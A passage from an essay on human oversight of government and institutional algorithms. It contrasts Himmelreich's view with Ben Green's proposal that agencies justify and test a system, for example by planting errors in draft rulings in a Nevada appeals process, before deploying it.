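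Himmelreich's argument is about decision-support systems, and it is most convincing where cases are numerous and similar and someone has measured the AI's accuracy. It gives little reason to reject mercy, because a merciful judge isn't trying to predict anything. It is also compatible with correctability, since a hospital could require doctors to follow an AI on individual scans while keeping the power to shut the AI off.

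### Making institutions justify a system before they use it

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, shares Himmelreich's doubts about individual reviewers but draws a different conclusion. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for such oversight and argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt flawed tools without asking whether they should be used, since a human is supposed to catch the errors.

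Green instead proposes placing the burden on institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives should then review the case and be able to reject it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, similarly treats human oversight as a necessary safeguard but proposes building it into the structure of organisations instead of relying on reactive approval.

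In Nevada, this would mean testing the referees as well as the tool. The department could plant errors in draft rulings, measure how many the referees correct in the time they will have on the job, and publish the result before the tool handles live appeals. If referees missed most of the errors, lawmakers could demand more time per file, narrow what the tool does, or reject it.

The proposal uses human judgement where its limits do less damage. A committee can take months over a decision, consult people who disagree and ask for more evidence. Someone supervising a robot or reviewing a stack of drafts can do none of these things. The proposal applies best to public agencies and other large organisations that plan to use one system on many people. A person using an AI agent at home or a doctor consulting a chatbot during a shift has no such committee.

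The weakness of having a committee approve a system is that one approval covers every later case. A careless committee therefore exposes all claimants to the same faulty tool, whereas a careless referee harms only the claimants whose files they handle. Officials who have already spent money on a system may also produce a favourable test, and a good result can go out of date when the developer updates the model or the law changes. Agencies would therefore have to repeat the tests while the system is in use, and someone would need the authority and willingness to withdraw it.
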